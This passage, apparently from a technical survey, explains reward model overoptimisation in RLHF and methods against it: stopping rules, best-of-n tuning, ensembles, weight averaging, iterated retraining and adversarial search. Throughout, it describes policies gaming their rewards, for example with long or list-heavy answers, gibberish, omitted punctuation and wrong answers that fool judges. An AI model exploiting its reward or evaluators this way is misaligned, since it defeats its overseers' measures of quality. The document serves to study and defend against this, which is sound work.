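1. Let φ be the angle between the next step and the proxy's direction. The proxy gain per unit of movement is then ‖R‖ cos φ.
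2. The true reward is at most θ away from the proxy, so its angle with the step is at most φ + θ.
3. True reward falls only if its angle with the step is above 90°. This requires φ to be greater than 90° − θ, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ.

Training up to the stopping point cannot have lowered any true reward within angle θ of the proxy reward, but the next step would lower at least one of them.

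In the chatbot example, the proxy reward has a length of √5, or 2.24. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of movement before the edge and 1 after it. With θ at 53°, the threshold is 0.8 × 2.24 = 1.79, so training stops at the edge, where the true reward is highest along the path.

If the designers wrongly believed that the angle was at most 20°, the threshold would be 0.76 and training would continue to the end. In the worst case, setting θ too low allows as large a fall as having no stopping rule. Setting it too high is safe but stops training sooner than necessary.

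The rule can also stop a run that would have kept improving. Suppose the reward model gives warnings too little weight, and the true reward is x + 2y. This reward is only 37° from the proxy, but the rule still stops training at the edge. The true reward there is 2.5, and continuing would have raised it to 3.

### What caution costs

The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but stopping often lost a lot of true reward. The table shows this loss for policies trained with an entropy bonus. Some losses were negative, which means that stopping increased the true reward.

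| Simulated world | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly connected situations | 10% | 0.1% |
| Branching tree | 20% | 10% |
| Grid | 29% | 21% |
| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 36% |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |

Stopping often lost reward even where true reward would otherwise have fallen. A line fitted to those cases puts the average loss at 39% minus 1.9 times the size of the fall, though individual results were widely scattered around it. By this estimate, stopping gains reward on average only if the fall would exceed about a fifth of the distance between the worst and best possible policies. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

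The paper also describes a less wasteful variant for designers who can get better information. When the rule would end training, they instead get a more accurate proxy and a smaller θ, and continue. If these estimates keep improving towards the true reward, the method ends at the best policy.

The rule would be hard to use on a language model. Measuring how far a policy has moved requires the frequency of every possible answer, and estimates from samples take a lot of compute and are noisy. The angle θ is a bigger obstacle. For a single prompt, cos θ is the correlation between the two rewards over all possible answers, with each answer counted equally. Almost all token sequences are gibberish, so θ would depend mainly on how the reward model scores gibberish.

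### A target for each reward

Moskovitz and colleagues use trial runs to measure how high each reward can go before quality declines. They then train the policy to reach that value but not exceed it.

In one experiment, GPT-2, a small language model, had to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward was a fixed formula that compares the model's line with the one a person wrote. The other was a trained classifier that checks whether both lines have the same intent, such as asking a question. True quality was measured as an average of other automatic measures of wording and variety.

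The researchers first ran ten trials and fitted a surface to the results, with the two rewards as coordinates and quality as height. The highest point on the surface gave a target for each reward. These targets worked better than the ones found by training on each reward alone. The two sets of targets differed because the rewards are correlated.

The most successful version keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while making each reward match its target. During training, the weight on each reward grows while the reward is below its target and shrinks while the reward is above it. The weight can become negative, in which case training pushes the reward back down.

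This produced higher quality than standard PPO with fixed weights, which the researchers had also tuned over ten runs. The advantage remained when they trained both for three times as long. But the targets had to be fairly accurate. Quality levelled off sooner when the targets were 10% too low, and the policy overoptimised when they were 10% too high.

Nobody rated the conversations, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer them. One of the rewards was a fixed formula rather than learned. Dai and colleagues later applied the method to a single learned reward model, using a gold model to find the target.

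A target restricts only the average score, so a policy could still reach it by producing a few of the rare outputs with enormous errors that Kwa and colleagues analysed. Requiring the policy to stay close to the starting model would not prevent this.

### How many samples should best-of-n draw?

Best-of-n has no training run to stop, but designers still have to choose n. Khalaf and colleagues developed a method for this called HedgeTune. Designers score a sample of the reference policy's outputs with both the reward model and a more trusted measure, such as a larger model that is too slow for everyday use. They then rank the outputs by proxy score and estimate the average true quality r(u) at each rank u between 0 and 1. The best n satisfies

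∫ r(u) × (1 + n log u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The left side is the rate at which expected true quality changes with n.

Suppose that, when outputs are ranked by proxy score, those between the 80th and 99th percentiles are good. Everything below them is poor, and the top 1% are degenerate answers that fool the reward model. Best-of-n gives a good answer if no sample falls in the top 1% and at least one falls in the good range. The probability of this is 0.99ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ:

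| n | Chance of a good answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 15 | 82% |
| 50 | 60% |
| 300 | 5% |

The formula gives n = 14.5, and 15 is the best whole number.

HedgeTune relies on the theorem that the curve of true quality has at most one turning point. Where that holds, two checks identify the curve's shape: whether best-of-2 beats a single sample, and whether quality still rises with the score at the very top of the ranking. If both are true, more samples always help, and if neither is, more samples always hurt. If only the first is true, quality rises and then falls. If only the second is true, quality falls and then rises, and HedgeTune's formula gives the worst number of samples instead of the best.

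Khalaf and colleagues use only the two ends of the ranking to predict how quality changes with n in best-of-n sampling. The top does determine what happens for large n, but whether quality rises or falls at first depends on more than the bottom. If quality rises up to the 10th percentile and declines steadily from there, best-of-2 is already worse than a single sample.

A related method, soft best-of-n, draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). When λ = 0, every output is equally likely, and when λ is very large, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. Increasing λ helps as long as true quality and proxy rank remain positively correlated among the outputs the method picks.

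In one test, Khalaf and colleagues altered a reward model so that it misjudged only its top 5% of answers. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small reward models on a gold model's preferences and found settings that avoided the decline in true reward. When a reward model was misleading at every level of optimisation, the best setting was λ = 0, which selects answers without using its scores.

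Best-of-n doesn't change the underlying policy, so one round of trusted scoring can be enough. The result holds until someone changes the policy, the reward model or the kind of prompt. However, the sample must include enough top-ranked outputs. If designers label 100 outputs at random, there is a 37% chance that none comes from the top 1%, so it makes sense to label extra outputs from the top of the ranking.

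### Warning signs inside the reward model

In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for a sign of overoptimisation that can be detected during training without new labels. Their reward model compresses each answer into a list of numbers and computes the score from that list. It is trained with a penalty for keeping information in the list that doesn't help predict people's preferences.

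Miao and colleagues found that when a policy overoptimised, many of its answers became outliers in this compressed representation. An ordinary reward model did not show this pattern. The researchers proposed using the Cluster Separation Index, which measures how far the policy's answers have moved in the representation, to decide when to stop training.

The signal is plausible, since Huang, Xia and colleagues found that exploitative answers also have similar representations inside the policy's network. But an outlier is only an unusual answer, and a greatly improved policy may produce outliers too. Designers would still need some measurements of true quality to decide how high the index can safely go.

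The index could also miss exploits that the starting model already produces, such as the robot's tendency to open the wrong drawer, because they would hardly be outliers.

### When the judge becomes the target

None of these methods avoids the need for outside information about true quality:

| Method | What designers need | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Angle rule (Karwowski and colleagues) | An upper limit on the proxy's error | A limit set too low removes the protection |
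| Reward targets (Moskovitz and colleagues) | Quality measurements from earlier runs | Inaccurate targets |
| HedgeTune (Khalaf and colleagues) | Trusted scores for a sample of outputs | Too few scores for top-ranked outputs |
| Cluster Separation Index (Miao and colleagues) | A safe limit for the index | Exploits that look ordinary |
| Regular checks during training | A held-out judge or human raters | Choosing whatever the judge overrates |

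Regular checks are the most direct method. Designers can save checkpoints throughout the run and keep the one that a held-out judge scores highest, so they don't have to stop at exactly the right moment. But this is another form of best-of-n selection, with checkpoints in place of answers and the judge in place of the reward model.

Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-n to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Picking the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate causes the same problem. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and the judge measures each one's win rate with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The highest of the 20 measurements will be about 5.6 points too high on average, so a run that achieved nothing could appear to have made good progress.

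Testing the chosen checkpoint on new prompts removes this chance error but not the judge's biases. If the judge overrates long answers, it will tend to favour the checkpoint that writes the longest ones, on new prompts as well as old.

Choosing among 20 checkpoints is very weak optimisation compared with thousands of updates against a reward model, so a judge used only to choose checkpoints should remain useful for some time. The optimisation becomes stronger when designers also use the judge to choose the penalty weight, training data and reward targets across hundreds of runs. The judge's score then becomes another proxy, even though no policy has trained on it directly.

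Moskovitz and colleagues automated part of this process by replacing the ten trial runs with a single run, during which a search algorithm adjusted the reward targets and kept the changes that raised the quality score. This saved a lot of computing, but they judged the final policy by the same score, so the result doesn't show whether quality improved by any other measure.

Wahi argues that designers need evidence of quality that is independent of the score they optimise, and that a study should state what its independent evaluation really measures. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the final system with held-out human judgements and adversarial prompts, which people write to provoke failures. For these tests to stay independent, designers can't use the results to choose between checkpoints. If the system fails and they retrain it until it passes, they need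 a new test.

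## Do several reward models work better than one?

Penalties and early stopping limit how far a policy can exploit a reward model's errors, but they don't correct them. Designers can also train several reward models and combine their scores. Such an ensemble should be harder to exploit if the models make different mistakes.

### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules:

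- the mean of the scores
- the minimum, which is the lowest score any member gives
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts

Suppose five reward models score two answers. A sound answer gets 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1 and 1.9. A faulty answer contains a phrase that only the fifth model overrates, so it gets 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0 and 7.0.

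| Rule | Sound answer | Faulty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth model alone | 1.9 | 7.0 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Minimum | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 1.99 | −0.69 |

The mean reduces the faulty answer's lead from 5.1 points to 0.2, but still picks it. Both cautious rules pick the sound answer.

A cautious rule can also reject a good answer. An excellent but unusual answer might get 3.0, 3.5, 1.5, 4.0 and 3.0. Its mean is 3.0, but the minimum rule would reject it because its lowest score, 1.5, is below the sound answer's 1.8. The variance rule would give it 2.65 and pick it.

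The variance rule depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) instead subtracted the standard deviation, which doubles when the scores double.

Taking the minimum score across an ensemble can fail because each reward model's zero point is arbitrary and can differ from one prompt to the next. If one member scores every answer to a prompt three points lower than the others do, the minimum is nearly always that member's score, and the ensemble is in effect a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the training loss that pushes the scores of the two answers in each pair to add up to zero.

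### Five reward models with different seeds

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. They flipped 25% of its preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then trained five reward models on the same data with the same settings, varying only the random seed, which changed the order of the data and the starting weights of the final scoring layer. In the main experiments, each reward model had 44 million parameters and the policy had 1.4 billion.

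With best-of-n, neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation, even at n = 12,500 (8.4 nats), but using the ensemble's mean reward did when the labels were noisy. The ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with almost no loss in gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent it, and this lowered the final gold score considerably.

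The mean probably did worse because the policy moved towards answers that some members overrated. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5 times while a policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance rule.

Coste and colleagues argue that taking the minimum score across an ensemble prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one reward model doesn't overestimate the true reward. This is slightly too strong, because the condition guarantees only that the true reward is at least as high as the minimum score. If the minimum rises from 1 to 3 while the true reward falls from 5 to 4, the condition holds throughout, but the policy has got worse.

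### Different pretraining helps more

All five reward models in that experiment started from the same pretrained network. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a language model learns from general text. A much shorter fine-tuning stage then turns it into a reward model.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether shared pretraining makes an ensemble's members too similar. They pretrained T5, a language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

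The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. For the largest size, accuracy on pairs of Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. The models differed more under optimisation. When one of them picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its picks an average of 2.21 points higher than ordinary summaries. Reward models with the same pretraining scored those picks only 1.96 points higher, and those with different pretraining 1.68 points higher. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to one model, and less than half of this excess was detectable using models that shared its pretraining.

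Ensembles with different pretraining seeds also picked better summaries. Judged by a larger reward model, the best-of-64 picks beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of different fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% with an ensemble of different pretraining seeds. Both ensembles used the mean of their members' scores.

The difference was clearer in reinforcement learning. The table shows the larger model's average score for Reddit summaries under two KL penalty weights, again using the mean for the ensembles:

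| Reward used in training | Size of each reward model | Penalty 0.03 | Penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 770 million | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 770 million | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Five pretraining seeds | 770 million | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| Single reward model | 220 million | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 220 million | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Five pretraining seeds | 220 million | −0.34 | −0.82 |

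At the larger size, only the ensemble with different pretraining benefited from the lighter penalty. At the smaller size, every policy got worse, although the ensembles reduced the damage.

The rule for combining the reward models' scores mattered less than which models were in the ensemble. With the largest reward models, taking the minimum score gave a win rate of 88.3% in the best-of-64 test, slightly below the mean's 90.0%. Cautious rules such as the minimum did slightly better only for smaller models on the Reddit task.

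### Exploits that every member rewards

Even different pretraining didn't remove some exploits. Eisenstein and colleagues found several by comparing the trained policies' outputs with the preference data:

| Task | Change after training on the ensemble |
|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | About 50% of answers were lists, compared with 8% in the preference data |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled, and so did the longest passage copied from the post |
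| Factual news summaries | Summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers |

The policies trained on individual members changed in the same directions. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, so raters showed no clear preference for them. In the Reddit data, raters preferred slightly longer summaries, and training greatly exaggerated this preference. The shorter news summaries probably scored well because a summary with fewer details has fewer chances to contradict its source.

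Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble can measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

The invented reward for answer length shows how this defeats all three rules. Suppose five reward models give 0.018, 0.019, 0.020, 0.021 and 0.022 points per word, while true quality still peaks at 200 words:

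| Rule | 200 words | 2,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.0 | 40 |
| Minimum | 3.6 | 36 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 3.96 | 36 |

Disagreement does grow with length, but too slowly. The variance rule would keep rewarding extra words until the answer reached 10,000.

### Why the two papers differ in tone

Coste and colleagues conclude that cautious ensembles "practically" eliminate overoptimisation in their best-of-n tests, while Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Both groups found that ensembles usually beat single reward models, and several differences in method can explain why their conclusions differ.

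How much an ensemble of reward models helps probably depends most on the labels. Randomly flipped labels don't consistently favour any feature, so the errors they cause can differ between models that see the data in different orders. But human raters can have consistent biases, such as preferring longer responses, and every model in the ensemble can learn them.

The two groups also checked for reward hacking differently. Coste and colleagues checked whether the gold score fell, which would miss any exploit that the gold model also overrates. Eisenstein and colleagues examined the outputs and used a second judge, the language model PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the preference data. Judging with PaLM 2 revealed more reward hacking than judging with the larger T5 reward model, which had been trained on that data.

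Coste and colleagues tracked quality during runs of 3,000 steps, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each penalty weight. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a policy partway through training may not yet have found the highest-scoring outputs at its KL divergence. The shorter runs may therefore have missed some exploits.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

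Scoring an answer with an ensemble of five reward models takes about five times the memory and computation of scoring it with one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the models' weights instead of their scores, which produces a single network of ordinary size. Designers still have to train each model, but they may already have trained several while searching for good settings.

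Averaging the weights of several reward models works when they share their pretraining, because fine-tuning leaves their weights compatible. It usually fails for unrelated networks, which can store the same ability in different places. Ramé and colleagues averaged models that differed in the order of the data, the training settings and the checkpoint from which fine-tuning began. But the method can't combine models with different pretraining seeds, and varying those seeds helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

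Averaging the weights of several reward models saves computing and can also reduce the influence of features that few training runs learn. In a simplified two-layer model, a feature learned by a fraction p of the runs has an influence of p when designers average scores, but p² when they average weights. A quirk that one run in five learns has an influence of 0.2 if they average scores and 0.04 if they average weights. When Ramé and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels, the weight-averaged network memorised fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble that averaged scores, and it was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries.

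A feature that every run learns keeps a weight of 1 under both methods. Weight averaging therefore removes quirks of individual runs but not a bias that all the runs share.

In reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained on a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The language model that labelled the training data also judged the comparisons, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer the WARM policy. Averaging more reward models delayed the fall in quality but didn't prevent it. Peak quality was no higher with ten models than with six, possibly because the four extra models were less accurate.

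Ramé and colleagues compared WARM only with a two-member ensemble of scores, to save computing. WARM also did better when it had just two members itself, but the experiment doesn't show how it compares with the five-member ensembles that other researchers use.

### How many independent models is an ensemble worth?

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how much averaging helps when errors overlap. Suppose J reward models have errors with the same variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is r. The variance of the sum of their errors contains J terms of σ² and J(J − 1) terms of rσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the average error:

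σ² × (1 + (J − 1)r) / J

With independent errors, the variance would be σ²/J. The ensemble is therefore worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

independent reward models. For J = 5 and r = 0.6, this is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. As J grows, the number approaches 1/r, so it can never exceed 1.7 when r = 0.6:

| Reward models in the ensemble | Worth when r = 0.6 | Worth when r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
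| 5 | 1.47 | 2.78 |
| 20 | 1.61 | 4.17 |
| Unlimited | 1.67 | 5.00 |

Averaging two reward models whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 reduces error variance as much as averaging an unlimited number whose errors have a correlation of 0.6. This helps explain why varying the pretraining can help more than adding fine-tuning runs. It is also consistent with Coste and colleagues' finding that ensembles of four and five models performed about equally well.

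In the earlier example of a reward model whose noise varied as much as the true value, best-of-100 sampling raised true value by 1.77. Averaging five such models whose errors had a correlation of r = 0.6 would increase the gain to 1.93, and averaging an unlimited number would increase it to 1.98. Five models with independent errors would increase it to 2.29.

Averaging several reward models can reduce only the errors that differ between them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that training on a proxy reward works nearly as well as training on the true reward if the two rewards are close enough on the starting model's outputs. The average of many reward models approaches the true reward on those outputs only if the models' errors cancel out.

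### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that errors shared by the reward models cannot be detected from their scores alone, even by checking where the models disagree.

Suppose five reward models all give an answer 4 points. The answer may be worth 4 points, or it may be worth 1 point because it relies on an invented source, and all five models have overrated it by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the scores can distinguish them. In general, adding any amount to an answer's true value and subtracting the same amount from every model's error leaves the scores unchanged.

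Disagreement can even be lowest when the ensemble is least useful. If the members have no consistent differences in their zero points, the expected variance between their scores is

σ² × (J − 1)(1 − r) / J

If the errors of five reward models each have mean zero and variance σ², and every pair has correlation r, then a higher r reduces the models' disagreement but makes their average less accurate. When r = 0.6, the expected disagreement, measured as the average squared distance from the ensemble's mean score, is 0.32σ², and the variance of the average error is 0.68σ². When r = 0.95, disagreement falls to 0.04σ², but the variance of the average error rises to 0.96σ². Someone who tracked only disagreement would wrongly conclude that the ensemble had become more reliable.

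Researchers therefore need outside evidence of quality. They often use a stronger judge, but if it scores an answer too low, every member appears to have overrated that answer, so the judge's random mistakes look like errors that all the members share. Afrin and Shihab show that comparing against two judges removes this distortion if the judges' errors are independent. In a simulation with a true error variance of 0.625, the estimate was 1.626 with one noisy judge and 0.623 with two.

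Real judges may not satisfy that condition. Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models as judges and found a rank correlation between them of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the two often ranked answers in opposite orders.

### Audits of real models

Afrin and Shihab measured the errors of four public reward models from three model families, using a fifth model from another family as the judge. The errors overlapped so much that the four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The judge's own errors could have made this figure too low, but combining the models also brought only a modest benefit. In best-of-32 sampling with one small language model, the ensemble reduced the average overestimate of the chosen answer's quality from 1.19 to 0.80. The gap in quality between the chosen answer and the best available one fell only from 1.80 to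 1.62.

A second audit used school mathematics problems with known answers, so it didn't need a learned judge. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and at least one answer was correct for 44 of them. Afrin and Shihab compared several ways of using five reward models to choose an answer:

| Rule | Problems with a correct choice |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
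| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean minus a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights chosen to reduce correlated error | 13 |

The differences from the mean are too small to be reliable. Across all possible ensembles, using five models instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8. The mean still failed to pick a correct answer on 32 of the 44 problems where one was available. The language model that wrote the answers got only about 3% of them right, so the result may not apply to stronger language models.

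Language models that grade or answer questions can also make correlated errors. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Correlated errors explain only part of the gap between the vote and the best model, because the vote also gives weaker models equal weight.

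These audits selected among existing answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small language model against an ensemble of judges from four model families. One judge was the model being trained, and the other three were frozen. Each judge estimated the probability that a mathematics answer was correct, and the reward was the average of the logs of those probabilities.

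This average gives low scores more weight than an ordinary mean does. If three judges give an answer a 99% chance of being correct and the fourth gives it 1%, that answer scores lower than one to which all four give 50%. The policy still learned to write wrong answers that most of the judges scored highly. As with a single judge, accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward continued to rise.

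In a separate run, Rentschler and Roberts used only the policy itself as the judge and included the true answer in 1% of the prompts they gave it. Accuracy declined only slightly during long training. When 10% of the prompts included the true answer, accuracy remained stable.

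## Can the reward model itself be made harder to exploit?

Averaging several reward models doesn't remove the errors they share. Dealing with those errors requires changing what the reward model learns or how training uses its score.

### Retraining on the policy's latest answers

A frozen reward model has no training data on the kinds of answers the policy later learns to generate. Designers can supply that data in rounds. In each round, the policy generates new answers, people compare them, a new reward model trains on the comparisons, and the policy trains against the new model.

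Gao and colleagues estimated how much this should help. In their formula for reinforcement learning, the gold score at distance d is d(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and each new reward model starts the formula again from zero. Each round then gains (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and all k rounds together gain

d(a − b·log d) + b·d·log k

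Retraining therefore adds b·d·log k to the gold score of a single long run. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4, a single run peaks at a gold score of about 1.8. Covering the same distance in four rounds adds about 2.5 points to that score.

The estimate assumes that a and b are the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together. Gao and colleagues expect the estimate to hold only up to some number of rounds, because their fitted law probably fails over very short distances.

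*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of RLHF on a policy with 410 million parameters. Most of the reward models had 70 million parameters, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled 1,000 new comparisons in each round. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive score at those distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

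Reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons, which used fresh answers, withstood optimisation much better than the first one, even though they had no more data. Training on the comparisons from all the rounds worked better still. However, the first reward model may have been unusually weak, since Gao and colleagues' reward models learned very little from fewer than 2,000 comparisons. Retraining could help less in a project that starts with more data.

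Restarting each round from the original model worked best. When training instead continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. By then it had lost much of its variety. Starting from a mixture of the latest policy's weights and its earlier ones gave steady improvement, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

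These results don't fit the formula well. Distances add up only if each round continues from the last policy, and that option failed. Restarting resets the distance, so its gain probably comes from the better reward model having a smaller b, not from the log k term. But the experiment isn't a clean test of the formula, because the early rounds ran well past their peaks, where the formula predicts little gain or a loss. A fairer test would stop each round near its peak and estimate a and b each time.

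Retraining also leaves the raters' own biases in place, such as a preference for flattery.

### Errors among the highest scores

Fresh comparisons are valuable partly because they include high-scoring answers. Suppose a reward model ranks every output correctly, except that a tenth of its top 1% are degenerate answers that belong at the bottom. They are 0.1% of all outputs, so the model still ranks about 99.8% of random pairs correctly. But best-of-1,000 sampling almost always picks from the top 1%. If the degenerate answers are spread evenly through that 1%, about 10% of picks are degenerate, which is 100 times their share of all outputs.

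Ranking errors within the top 1% of outputs are even harder to detect. If the reward model ranked those outputs at random and everything else perfectly, it would still get 99.995% of random pairs right, because both outputs come from the top 1% in only one pair in 10,000. But drawing more than a few hundred samples would bring almost no further improvement.

Wolf and colleagues argue that average scores hide this kind of error, so they rescaled the reward model's scores and the gold scores to the same mean and spread, then compared their whole distributions. The mismatch grew again at high KL divergence in all four rounds, most quickly in the first. This measure can reveal a problem but can't rule one out, because a reward model that ranked every answer backwards could produce the same distribution as the gold model.

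A direct remedy is to have people compare high-scoring answers with each other. Wolf and colleagues trace repeated retraining to a 2022 project by Bai and colleagues, who adopted it because their reward models had too little data on high-scoring answers.

### Searching for answers that fool the reward model

Designers can look for a reward model's errors before the policy finds them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a separate policy to do this. It had to write answers that the target reward model scored above the average for the starting policy's answers, but that a second reward model scored very low.

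For answers above that average, the search maximised r₁ − λr₂, where r₁ is the target's score, r₂ is the second model's score and λ was between 8 and 12. The large λ matters because two reward models can score the same excellent answer differently. In one test, the search succeeded 93% of the time by a strict standard, but only 16% when both scores had equal weight.

The search found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. The table shows how often it produced an answer that the target model preferred to an alternative but human judges thought was worse. The last column gives the same figure for a policy that had simply trained too long against the target:

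| Reward model | Example of an exploit | Search | Ordinary overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Leaving out punctuation | 79% | 18% |

People judged only about 50 samples for each method, but the differences are large. Language models were less reliable judges of the same attacks. For the 70-billion-parameter reward model, DeepSeek-R1's judgments gave a success rate of 71%, while Llama 405B's gave only 24%, which suggests that some of these answers also fool judge models.

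To repair the reward model, the researchers paired each exploit with an above-average answer from the starting policy and labelled the policy's answer as preferred, which required no human labels. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and searched for exploits again. After two rounds, the search no longer worked.

With real preference data, policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary one. In a separate gold-model experiment, the peak score was only slightly higher. The main benefit is therefore more room for error in deciding when to stop training. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so it would hardly have revealed this benefit.

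The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 exploits made the final policy worse, possibly because the exploits were too similar to one another. The search also depends on disagreement between two reward models, so it misses any error they share.

Bukharin and colleagues also found that disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05) among the starting policy's ordinary answers, but a correlation of −0.70 among the exploits. Disagreement is therefore useful for finding serious faults, but ensemble rules that penalise it throughout training may mostly add noise.

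### Removing a known shortcut

Sometimes designers know which feature a policy will exploit. The most common is length, which *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tried to remove from the score. Its reward model has two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and is trained so that their sum predicts which answer raters preferred. An extra term in the loss pushes the quality output's correlation with length towards zero and the length output's correlation with length towards one. Designers then discard the length output and train the policy on the quality output.

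Judges can favour long answers too, so the researchers trained policies with many settings and compared them at equal average answer length. At a given length, policies trained on the quality output usually scored higher than those trained on an ordinary reward model. They also did better than policies whose reward included a direct penalty for length.

The method can remove useful information, because longer answers are sometimes better. In the invented example, raters had good reason to prefer longer answers up to 200 words, and removing all correlation with length would discard that preference too.

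Zero correlation with length doesn't guarantee safety either. A quality score could be lowest at 125 words and rise with the square of the distance from there. If the training answers are spread evenly between 50 and 200 words, this score has no correlation with length, yet it would rate a 2,000-word answer far higher than any answer in the data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect decorrelation is hard to achieve, since they measure correlation on small batches and the policy will write unfamiliar answers.

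*HARVE* (2026) describes a way to edit a finished reward model without retraining it. In their last step, most reward models compute the score as a weighted sum of internal features, and the weights are called the reward head. If a direction in the feature space corresponds to a shortcut, designers can remove that direction from the weights so that movement along it no longer changes the score.

The method outperformed fine-tuning on the targeted shortcuts in eight open reward models, and the models largely kept their general accuracy. Removing a whole group of related directions worked better than removing the directions for style or for particular categories separately. This suggests that the shortcuts overlap inside the network, so an edit may also remove something useful. Both methods need someone to identify a shortcut first, so a policy can still exploit any that nobody has noticed.

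### Following the policy's internal features

Huang and colleagues proposed R2M, a method for keeping a reward model up to date with less compute. It gives the reward model the policy's internal activations as well as the text of each answer. After every policy update, it retrains only the reward head and a small module that reads the activations.

With Llama 3 8B as the policy, using R2M instead of a frozen reward model raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%. On Reddit summaries, a smaller policy's win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%.

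R2M retrains the reward model without new human judgements. For each prompt, it treats the answer the reward model scores highest as preferred and the one it scores lowest as rejected. If the reward model overrates apologies, an apologetic answer will often score highest, and retraining will strengthen the error.

The paper's own comparisons show this danger. Retraining the reward head on its own labels, without the activations, improved the Llama policy's win rate to 31.0% but reduced the win rate on summaries from 75.3% to 66.9%. Adding the activations without retraining made both results worse than with the ordinary reward model. The activations evidently contain useful information, but better benchmark results don't show that the policy has stopped exploiting the reward model.

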